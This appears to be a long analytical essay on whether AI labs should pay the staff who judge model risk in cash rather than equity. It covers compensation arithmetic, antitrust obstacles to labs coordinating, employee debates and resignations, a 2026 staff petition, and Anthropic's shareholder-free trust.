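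Both labs could raise the money by selling the shares they would otherwise have given to staff. At $83 a share, $8 billion is about 96 million Anthropic shares, a tenth of what the company sold at its listing and about half a percent of the company. Existing shareholders would own the same fraction as under the present system, apart from fees and any fall in price caused by the sale. OpenAI's investors have shown that they would buy, since in 2026, according to Sacra, they bought roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, more than the value of a year's grants. If OpenAI had sold them new shares instead and used the money for wages, its staff would have received a similar amount of cash without first holding the stock for years.

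Saving cash is therefore a weak reason for a leading lab to pay in equity, though it remains a good one for a small start-up. If the lab paid cash instead, its reported profit would barely change, because accounting rules already treat stock grants as an expense. Its "adjusted" profit, a measure many technology companies prefer, would be lower because it leaves out stock pay but not cash pay. Anthropic reported an adjusted margin of 15% for the third quarter but a loss under ordinary accounting rules.

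For 100 people who judge risk, the cost is too small to determine whether a lab should replace their equity. Anthropic's charge for its donation match was $2 billion in one quarter, more than six times what it would spend on these 100 people in a year. Exchanging the unvested shares they already hold would cost more, a one-time $1.6 billion at the staff average of $16 million each.

A separate pay scale has other drawbacks. Someone who moves from building models to testing them might have to give up their stock, which could make the safety team harder to staff, and colleagues might begin to treat evaluators as outsiders. The rest of the company may also take a warning more seriously from someone who stands to lose millions by giving it. That is a reason to pay evaluators in shares if the lab ignores good warnings, but cash is better if the larger problem is that evaluators talk themselves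 out of giving them. The lab could still learn whether a shareholder agrees with a warning, because most evaluators have colleagues with plenty of shares.

### When a cash offer loses to a rival's shares

Suppose two labs offer a recruit the same salary, but one adds $1.5 million in cash and the other adds $1.5 million in stock that vests in a year. A recruit who expects the shares to double will expect the stock to be worth $3 million, so the cash offer will seem much worse even though both offers cost the labs the same.

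A recruit who dislikes risk will discount that $3 million. To see by how much, let every doubling of the recruit's wealth matter equally to them, and let the shares have an equal chance of ending 80% above or 80% below their expected price. If the expected price is today's, the stock will be worth either $2.7 million or $300,000. For someone with $1 million in savings, the guaranteed sum *X* that is just as good satisfies

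(1 + *X*)² = (1 + 2.7) × (1 + 0.3),

with all amounts in millions, so *X* is about $1.19 million. This recruit should take the cash, and the lab could offer them $300,000 less than the stock would cost and still win. If they expect the shares to double, the two outcomes become $5.4 million and $600,000, and *X* rises to $2.2 million. The cash lab would then have to pay 47% more than the rival. The two offers are equally attractive when the recruit expects the shares to rise by about 30%.

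The next table repeats the calculation for people who are already rich. Each figure is the amount of cash they would value as much as $1.5 million in stock.

| What the person already has | Shares expected to stay level | Shares expected to double |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million in savings | $1.19 million | $2.20 million |
| $10 million in savings | $1.44 million | $2.78 million |
| $10 million in the same lab's shares | $0.56 million | $1.13 million |

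The last row describes the researcher in the standard example, if they have no other savings. More of the same stock is worth so little to them that they should prefer $1.5 million in cash even if they expect the price to double. Offering cash to long-serving staff, who also have the largest conflict of interest, could therefore be cheaper than offering it to outsiders.

Real employees seem more optimistic, or less worried about risk, than the last row assumes. Otherwise, many more of Anthropic's staff would have sold shares when they had the chance in early 2026. Those who kept their shares did so well that they may turn down cash now, although another doubling would require the company's value to rise from $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion.

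Another advantage of four-year grants over yearly cash is that the recruit in effect buys all four years' stock at the starting price. If a recruit receives $6 million in stock and the price doubles in the first year and then stays level, the grant pays $3 million a year, or $12 million in total. Someone who earns $1.5 million in cash at the end of each year and spends it all on the same shares gets only $6 million, because the price rose before they could buy. If the price halves instead, the grant pays only $3 million in total, while the cash is still $6 million. Index-linked pay can work the same way if the lab credits the whole $6 million to the account on the first day and lets it vest over four years. The lab would also need to buy the fund shares at the start, so its first year would cost up to four times as much as with yearly credits.

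### Mission as a substitute for pay

Some researchers accept less money to work on something they believe in, and a lab that doesn't offer equity needs to know how much less. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared job offers that the same young biologists had received from different employers, which is a good way to separate the value of the work from the ability of the worker. Companies that let their scientists publish research offered about 25% less.

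*Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019) reports a field experiment with a data-entry job. When the advertisement mentioned that the work had a social purpose, applications rose by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have raised them. The people it attracted were also more productive. But the job paid ordinary hourly wages, so the result may not apply to people who would have to give up a million dollars.

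Stern's 25% of a $2.5 million package is $625,000. That is well short of the $1.5 million the researcher would lose if the lab cancelled the stock without replacing it, but it would cover most of the $700,000 premium that a recruit with modest savings would want for missing a doubling in the stock's value. A lab with a strong mission might therefore be able to replace stock at its grant value, where an ordinary company would have to pay extra.

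Staff at AI labs also seem to choose employers for reasons other than pay. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes how Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 over the company's priorities and took nearly the same job at Anthropic. During Meta's recruiting drive in 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had refused to match individual offers because it would be unfair to equally good colleagues, and that many of the people Meta approached had turned it down. OpenAI had earlier kept Sutskever while paying him a fraction of what others offered. But Anthropic's staff were also choosing its shares over Meta's, and Anthropic's shares went on to rise more than twentyfold, so it is hard to tell whether they stayed out of loyalty or because the shares were a good investment.

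A mission also gives a lab less of an advantage in recruiting when every lab claims one. The biologists in Stern's study took lower pay for something that other employers didn't offer. A researcher who wants to make AI safe can choose between Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits, so a lab that cuts pay too far may lose the people who joined for its mission to another employer with the same one. The labs' current offers may also already be lower because of their missions, leaving less room for further cuts.

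Cash would probably change who applies. It should appeal to people who have few savings and families to support, people who dislike risk, and people who doubt that the lab's shares are worth their price. It would put off people who are sure that AI will soon transform the economy and that their employer will win. This might improve a release committee, because people who are less confident about the company may also look harder for problems. The effect on the whole lab is less clear, since some of the most confident people are excellent engineers who would join a rival instead. Cash might also attract people who care only about money. No study has measured any of these effects at an AI lab.

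### Companies that already pay in cash

Cameron notes that Anthropic, like most technology companies, often uses stock options to attract recruits. One successful exception is Netflix, which has long let its salaried staff choose each year how much of their pay to take as stock options and how much as cash. The options vest immediately, so employees don't forfeit them by leaving. To keep staff, Netflix pays each person about what they could earn elsewhere and reviews that pay often. Its record suggests that a large technology company can keep skilled people without unvested grants if it is willing to keep raising their pay.

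Letting staff choose between equity and cash would be cheap for an AI lab but would do little about the conflict of interest. Optimists would take the equity, leaving the cash to doubters, so the people who believe most strongly in the product would also have the most money at stake in it. A lab could let most of its staff choose and still require those who judge risk to take cash.

Trading firms compete with the labs for the same mathematicians and programmers, and they pay most of them in cash. Jane Street reportedly paid an average of about $1.4 million per employee in 2024, close to OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025. Its ordinary staff receive a salary and a yearly bonus, while a small group of senior people own the firm. This is good evidence that very high cash pay can attract the people AI labs want. But it is a poor model for reducing the incentive to race, because the bonuses depend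 on how much the firm made that year and how much the employee contributed.

A distinction Lessin draws in The Information may explain why trading firms can do without shares. A bank or consultancy earns its money one transaction at a time, so it can pay people for what they did last year. A technology start-up builds an asset that may produce most of its income later, and shares let the people who built it benefit. This argument for shares was strong when a lab's revenue was years away, but it is weaker for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue Sacra estimates had reached $80 billion a year by the end of October.

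Trading firms also keep people with contracts that stop them from working for a competitor for months or years after they leave. Such contracts are void in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. They can be enforceable in London, where DeepMind is based, and DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers on full pay for up to a year on condition that they don't join a rival. This costs far less than large grants and doesn't depend on the share price, but it makes it harder for someone unhappy with a lab's safety record to leave for a more careful one.

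A deferred bonus of a fixed dollar amount is the simplest legal way to retain staff in California. Paying the bonus upfront and requiring people who leave to repay it is riskier, because a state law that took effect in January 2026 restricts such agreements. The law allows them for some signing bonuses, but only if the required stay is no longer than two years and the amount to repay shrinks over that time.

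### Why one lab moving alone pays the whole cost

If Anthropic replaced stock with cash at its grant value, it would spend $8 billion a year. To match a rival's offer to recruits who expect the rival's shares to double, it would have to add about $700,000 per person. It couldn't tell which recruits were that optimistic, so it would have to offer everyone the same, adding another $3.7 billion. The people who benefit from a more careful lab are mostly outside it, and they wouldn't pay any of this. Rivals might even gain, because they could hire the engineers who preferred shares.

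In theory, the labs could solve this if they all stopped paying staff in equity at the same time. Recruits could then no longer get equity from another lab, and the $3.7 billion premium would largely disappear. Staff could still choose start-ups or other technology companies, but few of those can offer the same work.

In the United States, such an agreement would probably be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, including those that restrain competition for workers. Courts treat an agreement between competing employers to fix pay as illegal in itself, so the employers can't defend it by showing that the pay was fair. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. In April 2025 it won its first jury conviction for wage-fixing, against a man who conspired to hold down nurses' pay in Las Vegas.

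In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops short-term credit. The Supreme Court ruled that credit terms were part of the price, so agreeing to end credit was price-fixing. An agreement among labs to stop offering stock looks very similar, and it wouldn't help the labs much to argue that they were changing only the form of pay and not the amount. Staff who had lost millions in expected gains would have a strong reason to sue.

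A safety motive would probably not make the agreement legal either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. The labs could reply that they would still compete on salary, whereas the engineers had agreed not to compete on price. No court has ruled on a safety agreement about the form of pay, so the outcome isn't certain, but few company lawyers would want to take the risk.

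In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit one another's engineers. Companies can be sued even for exchanging detailed pay plans if doing so lowers wages.

Each lab may still change its pay on its own and publish its reasons, as long as it has no understanding with its rivals that they will follow. A lab that wants its rivals to make the same change could first ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan, though the answer would not stop employees from suing. It would be safer for Congress to require every leading lab to use cash or broad funds to pay the people who judge risk, much as it already restricts what federal officials own. The antitrust laws allow competitors to lobby together for such a rule. Because the rule would apply equally to all the labs, none would lose recruits to a rival by obeying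 it.

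## What lab staff have said and done about their own shares

AI researchers have argued in public over whether the people who judge risk should be paid in cash. Some participants hold large amounts of lab stock, and a few people have given theirs up.

### The case for paying evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed that labs pay cash to the staff who decide whether a new model is safe to build or release. Like nearly all lab staff, they received much of their pay in equity, which Scholl wrote would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Anyone whose job was to raise safety concerns could therefore lose a lot of money by doing so. Scholl thought the labs were getting this much more basic matter wrong while people worried about AI spent years debating elaborate safety schemes.

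Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had suggested something similar and passed on the best objection he knew. An evaluator who owns as much stock as everyone else loses money by giving a warning, so colleagues have good reason to think it is sincere. Equal pay also keeps evaluators part of the team, and employees may accept a very expensive decision from a colleague that they would resent from someone they see as an outsider.

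The objection is partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. An evaluator with shares warns that a model is dangerous for 50% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. An evaluator paid in cash warns more readily, for 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones.

| | Evaluator with shares | Evaluator paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 10 dangerous models | 5 | 8 |
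| Warnings about the 90 safe models | 4.5 | 18 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous, given a warning | 53% | 31% |

The shareholder's warnings are more convincing only because the shareholder warns less often, and five dangerous models get through without a warning. If managers hold back a model only when they think it is more likely dangerous than safe, they will act on the shareholder's warnings but ignore those of the evaluator paid in cash, so that evaluator's warnings will stop no dangerous models. If a 25% chance of danger is enough for managers to hold back a model, they will stop eight dangerous models with the cash-paid evaluator instead of five with the shareholder, but they will also hold back 18 safe ones. Much of the problem goes away if evaluators report a probability instead of a yes or no, because managers can then tell a strong warning from a weak one.

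Scholl replied that in a sound process, the evaluator estimates the risk as objectively as possible and the company then responds as it has decided to, preferably in advance, for that level of risk. Scholl considered the process broken if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money they lost by speaking. Greenblatt agreed but didn't expect the labs to have a sound process, and thought it was hard to choose the right responses in advance. He cared mainly about how often evaluators would fail to give a warning and how often everyone else would ignore one. He still favored cash.

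In a later discussion of the same question, one participant pointed out that adding "this isn't good for my shares either" to a warning might persuade colleagues but would do little to persuade the public. Outsiders often can't tell what is good for a lab's business, and many believe that talk of human extinction is a way to sell AI. They can more easily trust an evaluator who has no shares.

Other people suggested stranger kinds of pay. One was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. But that would exclude anyone without savings, and people who need money can be pressured. Another was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. It would fit the goal better than ordinary stock, but somebody would have to decide when the world had improved enough to pay.

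### Who counts as an evaluator

The obvious candidates for cash pay are company leaders, safety researchers and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they have very different kinds of influence. A chief executive who rarely runs tests decides whether to release a model, and the red-teamers who spend all day testing may have no say in that decision.

Job titles are a poor guide to what lab staff do. More than a thousand lab employees signed a petition in July 2026, and the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) gives many of Anthropic's signers the title "Member of Technical Staff" or no title at all. One signer with that title, Nicholas Joseph, wrote in a comment that he leads pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. Another is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how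 Claude should behave. Scholl thought Carlsmith's job involved judging whether a model was safe to train or deploy, though few people would call that job risk evaluation.

A lab could instead define the group by what people do for a particular release, and include anyone who votes on it or signs a report the voters rely on. An engineer who happened to find a serious flaw would still not be covered, and would lose money if reporting it delayed the model. For that reason, one participant wanted all technical and policy staff to give up equity, but admitted that this might be too expensive. At Anthropic, it would cost billions of dollars a year instead of about $300 million.

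### Shareholders on their own judgment

Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for anything that would hurt the company commercially. He already owned shares in listed companies whose value depends on AI. He planned to keep his finances secure enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic, or see its stock and the rest of the industry fall, but he expected some risk that his holdings would still distort his judgment.

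Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking any equity. Carlsmith answered that it could bias his estimate of a danger, and that even with a perfectly accurate one, what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. He granted that refusing the equity would do a lot to solve both problems, though he might still avoid making trouble in order to protect his salary. But he wasn't willing to turn down that much money lightly, because he could donate it and because he valued security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He would accept the equity for now and keep thinking about whether to give it up later.

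Carlsmith deserves credit for listing the selfish reasons along with the charitable ones. But a choice made "for now" costs more to reverse when the share price is rising. Stock worth $1 million when Anthropic was valued at $350 billion in early 2026 was worth roughly $4 million at the November listing. Someone who found it hard to refuse $1 million would presumably find it harder to give up $4 million.

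Carlsmith also distinguished several policies that people tend to confuse. A lab could pay all its staff in cash. It could pay only its safety staff in cash, at the same total value as everyone else's package. If it did neither, safety staff could still refuse their stock, perhaps under pressure from others who care about safety. Under that last policy, a safety researcher offered $1 million in salary and $1.5 million in stock would take a 60% pay cut, while a colleague who made models more capable kept the whole package. Carlsmith worried that good researchers who care somewhat about safety and a lot about money would then choose to work on capabilities instead. Voluntary refusals would probably also come mostly from the people least influenced by money, so they would remove little of the bias.

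Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their equity to charity, thought the stock had almost no effect on their decisions. They couldn't remember thinking about it when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They argued that losing all their shares would remove only about 1% of their charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues with similar values held far more. They thought their friends and workplace influenced them much more, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered ten times as much as equity.

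Somebody replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The valuation experiments support both the employee and this reply, since the agents underestimated their own bias but were biased even when paid a flat fee. But a lab can do more about pay than about its staff's friendships, and a large bias from one source is no reason to leave a smaller one in place. The employee's testimony also conflicts with Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 admission that the prospect of equity had kept them from pressing a concern about who would control OpenAI.

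In April 2024, Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder and president, Daniela Amodei, whether the couple might convert their equity into cash. Karnofsky was about to work on AI policy at a think tank, and Scholl guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most from a pause. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) replied that his wife had no plan to sell all of the equity, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important votes. He added that, in any case, nobody would think him impartial while he was married to the company's president.

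The last reason is convincing for him but not for her, since she runs the company and her stake gives her a reason to favor growth. The point about votes was good in 2024 but is weaker now that the founders can give away nearly all their ordinary stock without losing control.

### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. On Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, and Altman was back within days.

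At the time, staff were waiting to sell some of their equity to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, up from about $29 billion earlier in the year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. If the valuation had fallen back to $29 billion, someone with $10 million in equity would have lost $6.6 million. Staff therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back, and they did want him back. The sale went ahead in early 2024.

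The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everyone signed it. At most about 70 people did not. Even if all of them came from the half of the staff with the smallest stakes, more than 80% of that half would still have signed. People with little to lose on the sale behaved much like people with a lot to lose, which suggests that something other than the size of their stake moved them.

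Employees had many possible reasons to sign the letter. The board never fully explained the dismissal, and many employees liked Altman or feared that the company would fall apart. Refusing to sign would have been conspicuous once most colleagues had signed. A rescue was also under way before the letter appeared. According to The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), a summary of an interview with Greg Brockman, planning for a backup company called Phoenix began at Altman's house the morning after the dismissal.

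It also isn't clear that the signers were choosing money over safety, since the board hadn't accused Altman of releasing a dangerous model. But they did complain in their letter that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That could in principle be true for a nonprofit set up to make AI safe, and staff who owned a share of the company had an obvious financial reason to reject it.

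OpenAI's independent directors held no equity, and they dismissed the chief executive but could not keep him out once the staff threatened to leave. Paying a few overseers in cash would not have changed that. If the staff had also been paid in cash, they would have lost nothing from a cancelled share sale, but they could still have left for the jobs at Microsoft.

### People who gave up shares

Resigning can be a much better test than signing a letter, because people who resign can give up a lot of money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and posted on X about unsafe development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His first shares would have vested two months later, around the time of the company's stock market listing. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's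 valuation".

The size of Coxon's grant isn't public. If it was $6 million over four years, and an eighth of it vested after six months, he gave up $750,000 by not waiting another two months. Someone motivated mainly by equity would have stayed until the vesting date, so at least one researcher cared more about something else.

Coxon did still own equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which would have made the loss easier to bear. It also complicates the claim that he had nothing to gain, because an attack that slowed down only Anthropic could have made him a little money. On the assumptions of the standard example, $1 million of OpenAI equity would rise by $50,000 if Anthropic alone slowed down and fall by $300,000 in a joint pause. But Coxon's warning was about everyone who builds advanced AI, and he would have lost money if it had led to a general slowdown.

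Forfeiting the shares probably made him more believable, as the argument about costly warnings suggests. It can't explain most of the attention he received, because his post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported on the shares. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to.

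When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, so he didn't lose his. The threat of losing equity had served to keep former employees quiet, and an unknown number of them had signed.

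That number matters because resignations like these are easy to see, while people who quietly stay until their next vesting date are not. Axios notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, resigned over safety only after years of work, presumably with their stock vested. A lab could learn more from its own records. If equity keeps people who have lost confidence in the company from leaving, resignations should cluster just after vesting dates, especially among people with large grants.

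Several of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him and stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger has worked there for several years and presumably owns a lot of stock, and he wrote this when the company was two months away from selling shares to the public. His comment is evidence against the idea that shareholders always protect the share price. But a comment like that costs an employee far less than leaving. If it lowered the price by 0.1%, a person with $10 million in shares would lose $10,000, whereas resigning at the listing would have cost the average employee about $16 million in unvested stock.

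### The petition of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the petition that Carlsmith and Joseph signed, appeared on July 28, 2026. It warned that AI systems might soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and said that industry and governments might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development.

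By akrolsmir's count, 1,134 people signed on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. Coxon signed on the first day, as did Amodei and several other Anthropic founders.

Anthropic supplied the most signers, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. Its 533 signers were about a tenth of the staff it had in November. This is evidence against the idea that employees simply protect their shares, because if they did, labs like Anthropic, whose value depends most on new models, should have supplied the fewest signers. It doesn't show that equity has no effect, because Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, and employees may find it easier to sign something that their chief executive has signed.

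Signing was also very cheap. Suppose the petition raised the chance of a joint pause by five percentage points and each of the 1,324 signatures contributed equally. For a researcher who would lose $3 million in the pause, the expected cost of signing is

0.05 ÷ 1,324 × $3 million ≈ $113.

Almost anyone who was worried about AI would accept that loss. Amodei's signature presumably had more influence than an engineer's. If it alone raised the chance of a pause by one percentage point, and the pause cut the value of his roughly $20 billion stake by 30%, his expected loss from signing was $60 million. The founders' signatures are therefore more surprising than the engineers', at least if a pause would lower the value of Anthropic's shares.

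It might not hurt them, and the current leaders might even welcome rules that kept them ahead. According to Axios, Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, so management evidently didn't see the petition as a threat.

The petition also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said they wanted only the option of a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further and wrote that the labs had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Another, Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors carried on.

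Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers (267) were anonymous. Hiding a name doesn't protect the share price, so these people must have feared something else, such as their managers' disapproval or unwanted publicity. Paying them in cash instead of stock would not remove their main reason for caution.

Across all these episodes, fewer people acted when they had more to lose. More than a thousand signed a petition at a cost of perhaps $100 each, several publicly backed a critic of their own employer, and very few gave up shares. We would expect this pattern if money influenced their choices. But resigning also means losing a job, colleagues and any influence over what the lab does next, so the same pattern would probably appear at a lab that paid only in cash.

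### Staff pressure after the petition

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days later, Altman and Amodei both called for slower development, even though Altman had no direct equity and Amodei had billions of dollars of it. OpenAI also said it would delay its stock market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The delay means OpenAI's staff will depend on tender offers for longer if they want to sell their shares.

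Researchers have also pushed their employers on public policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Brockman also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized.

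Shareholders who cared only about the share price would be unlikely to have campaigned for audits, unless they thought weak rules would lead to a scandal or to harsher rules later. Curi mentions another explanation for OpenAI's change of course, that executives were adapting to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent. OpenAI itself says it changed course because its models were becoming more capable.

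An OpenAI investor told Curi that the best researchers are so scarce that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep them. High pay may also have helped these researchers speak up, because people with large savings can risk annoying their employer. But salary-heavy pay would provide those savings sooner, without giving researchers a stake in the next release.

Unvested stock has the opposite effect, because people generally lose it when they are fired. On October 1, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi sees the dismissals as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent, while OpenAI said the three had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Either way, colleagues with millions in unvested stock had a reason to be more careful about what they said.

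### Trustees without shares

Anthropic already has one group of overseers who hold none of its stock. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. When Anthropic announced a later trustee, it said that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and that the new ones have no financial stake in it.

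The trust's power has grown. At first it chose one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board actions. By the time of the listing, they could elect and remove a majority of the directors through a class of stock that carries votes but no economic rights, according to Anthropic's filing.

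This shows that a leading lab can find capable people to oversee it without paying them in shares, and that investors will still buy its stock. It is weaker evidence on whether such people make better decisions. The trustees choose directors and give advice, and there is no public record of them blocking a release. The rule also covers only the trustees, not the directors they choose, and public companies usually pay directors partly in stock. A trustee who runs a charity could still gain from a high share price if Anthropic's staff donate to the charity.

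The trustees also depend on information from staff who own shares. If owning stock leads the people who test a model to underestimate its dangers, the trustees will start from too low an estimate. Scholl's proposal covers those testers, while Anthropic's rule covers only the trustees. OpenAI's directors had no shares in 2023 either, and employees who did have shares reversed the board's decision in less than a week. In a similar dispute, Anthropic's trustees would face staff with far more money at stake.
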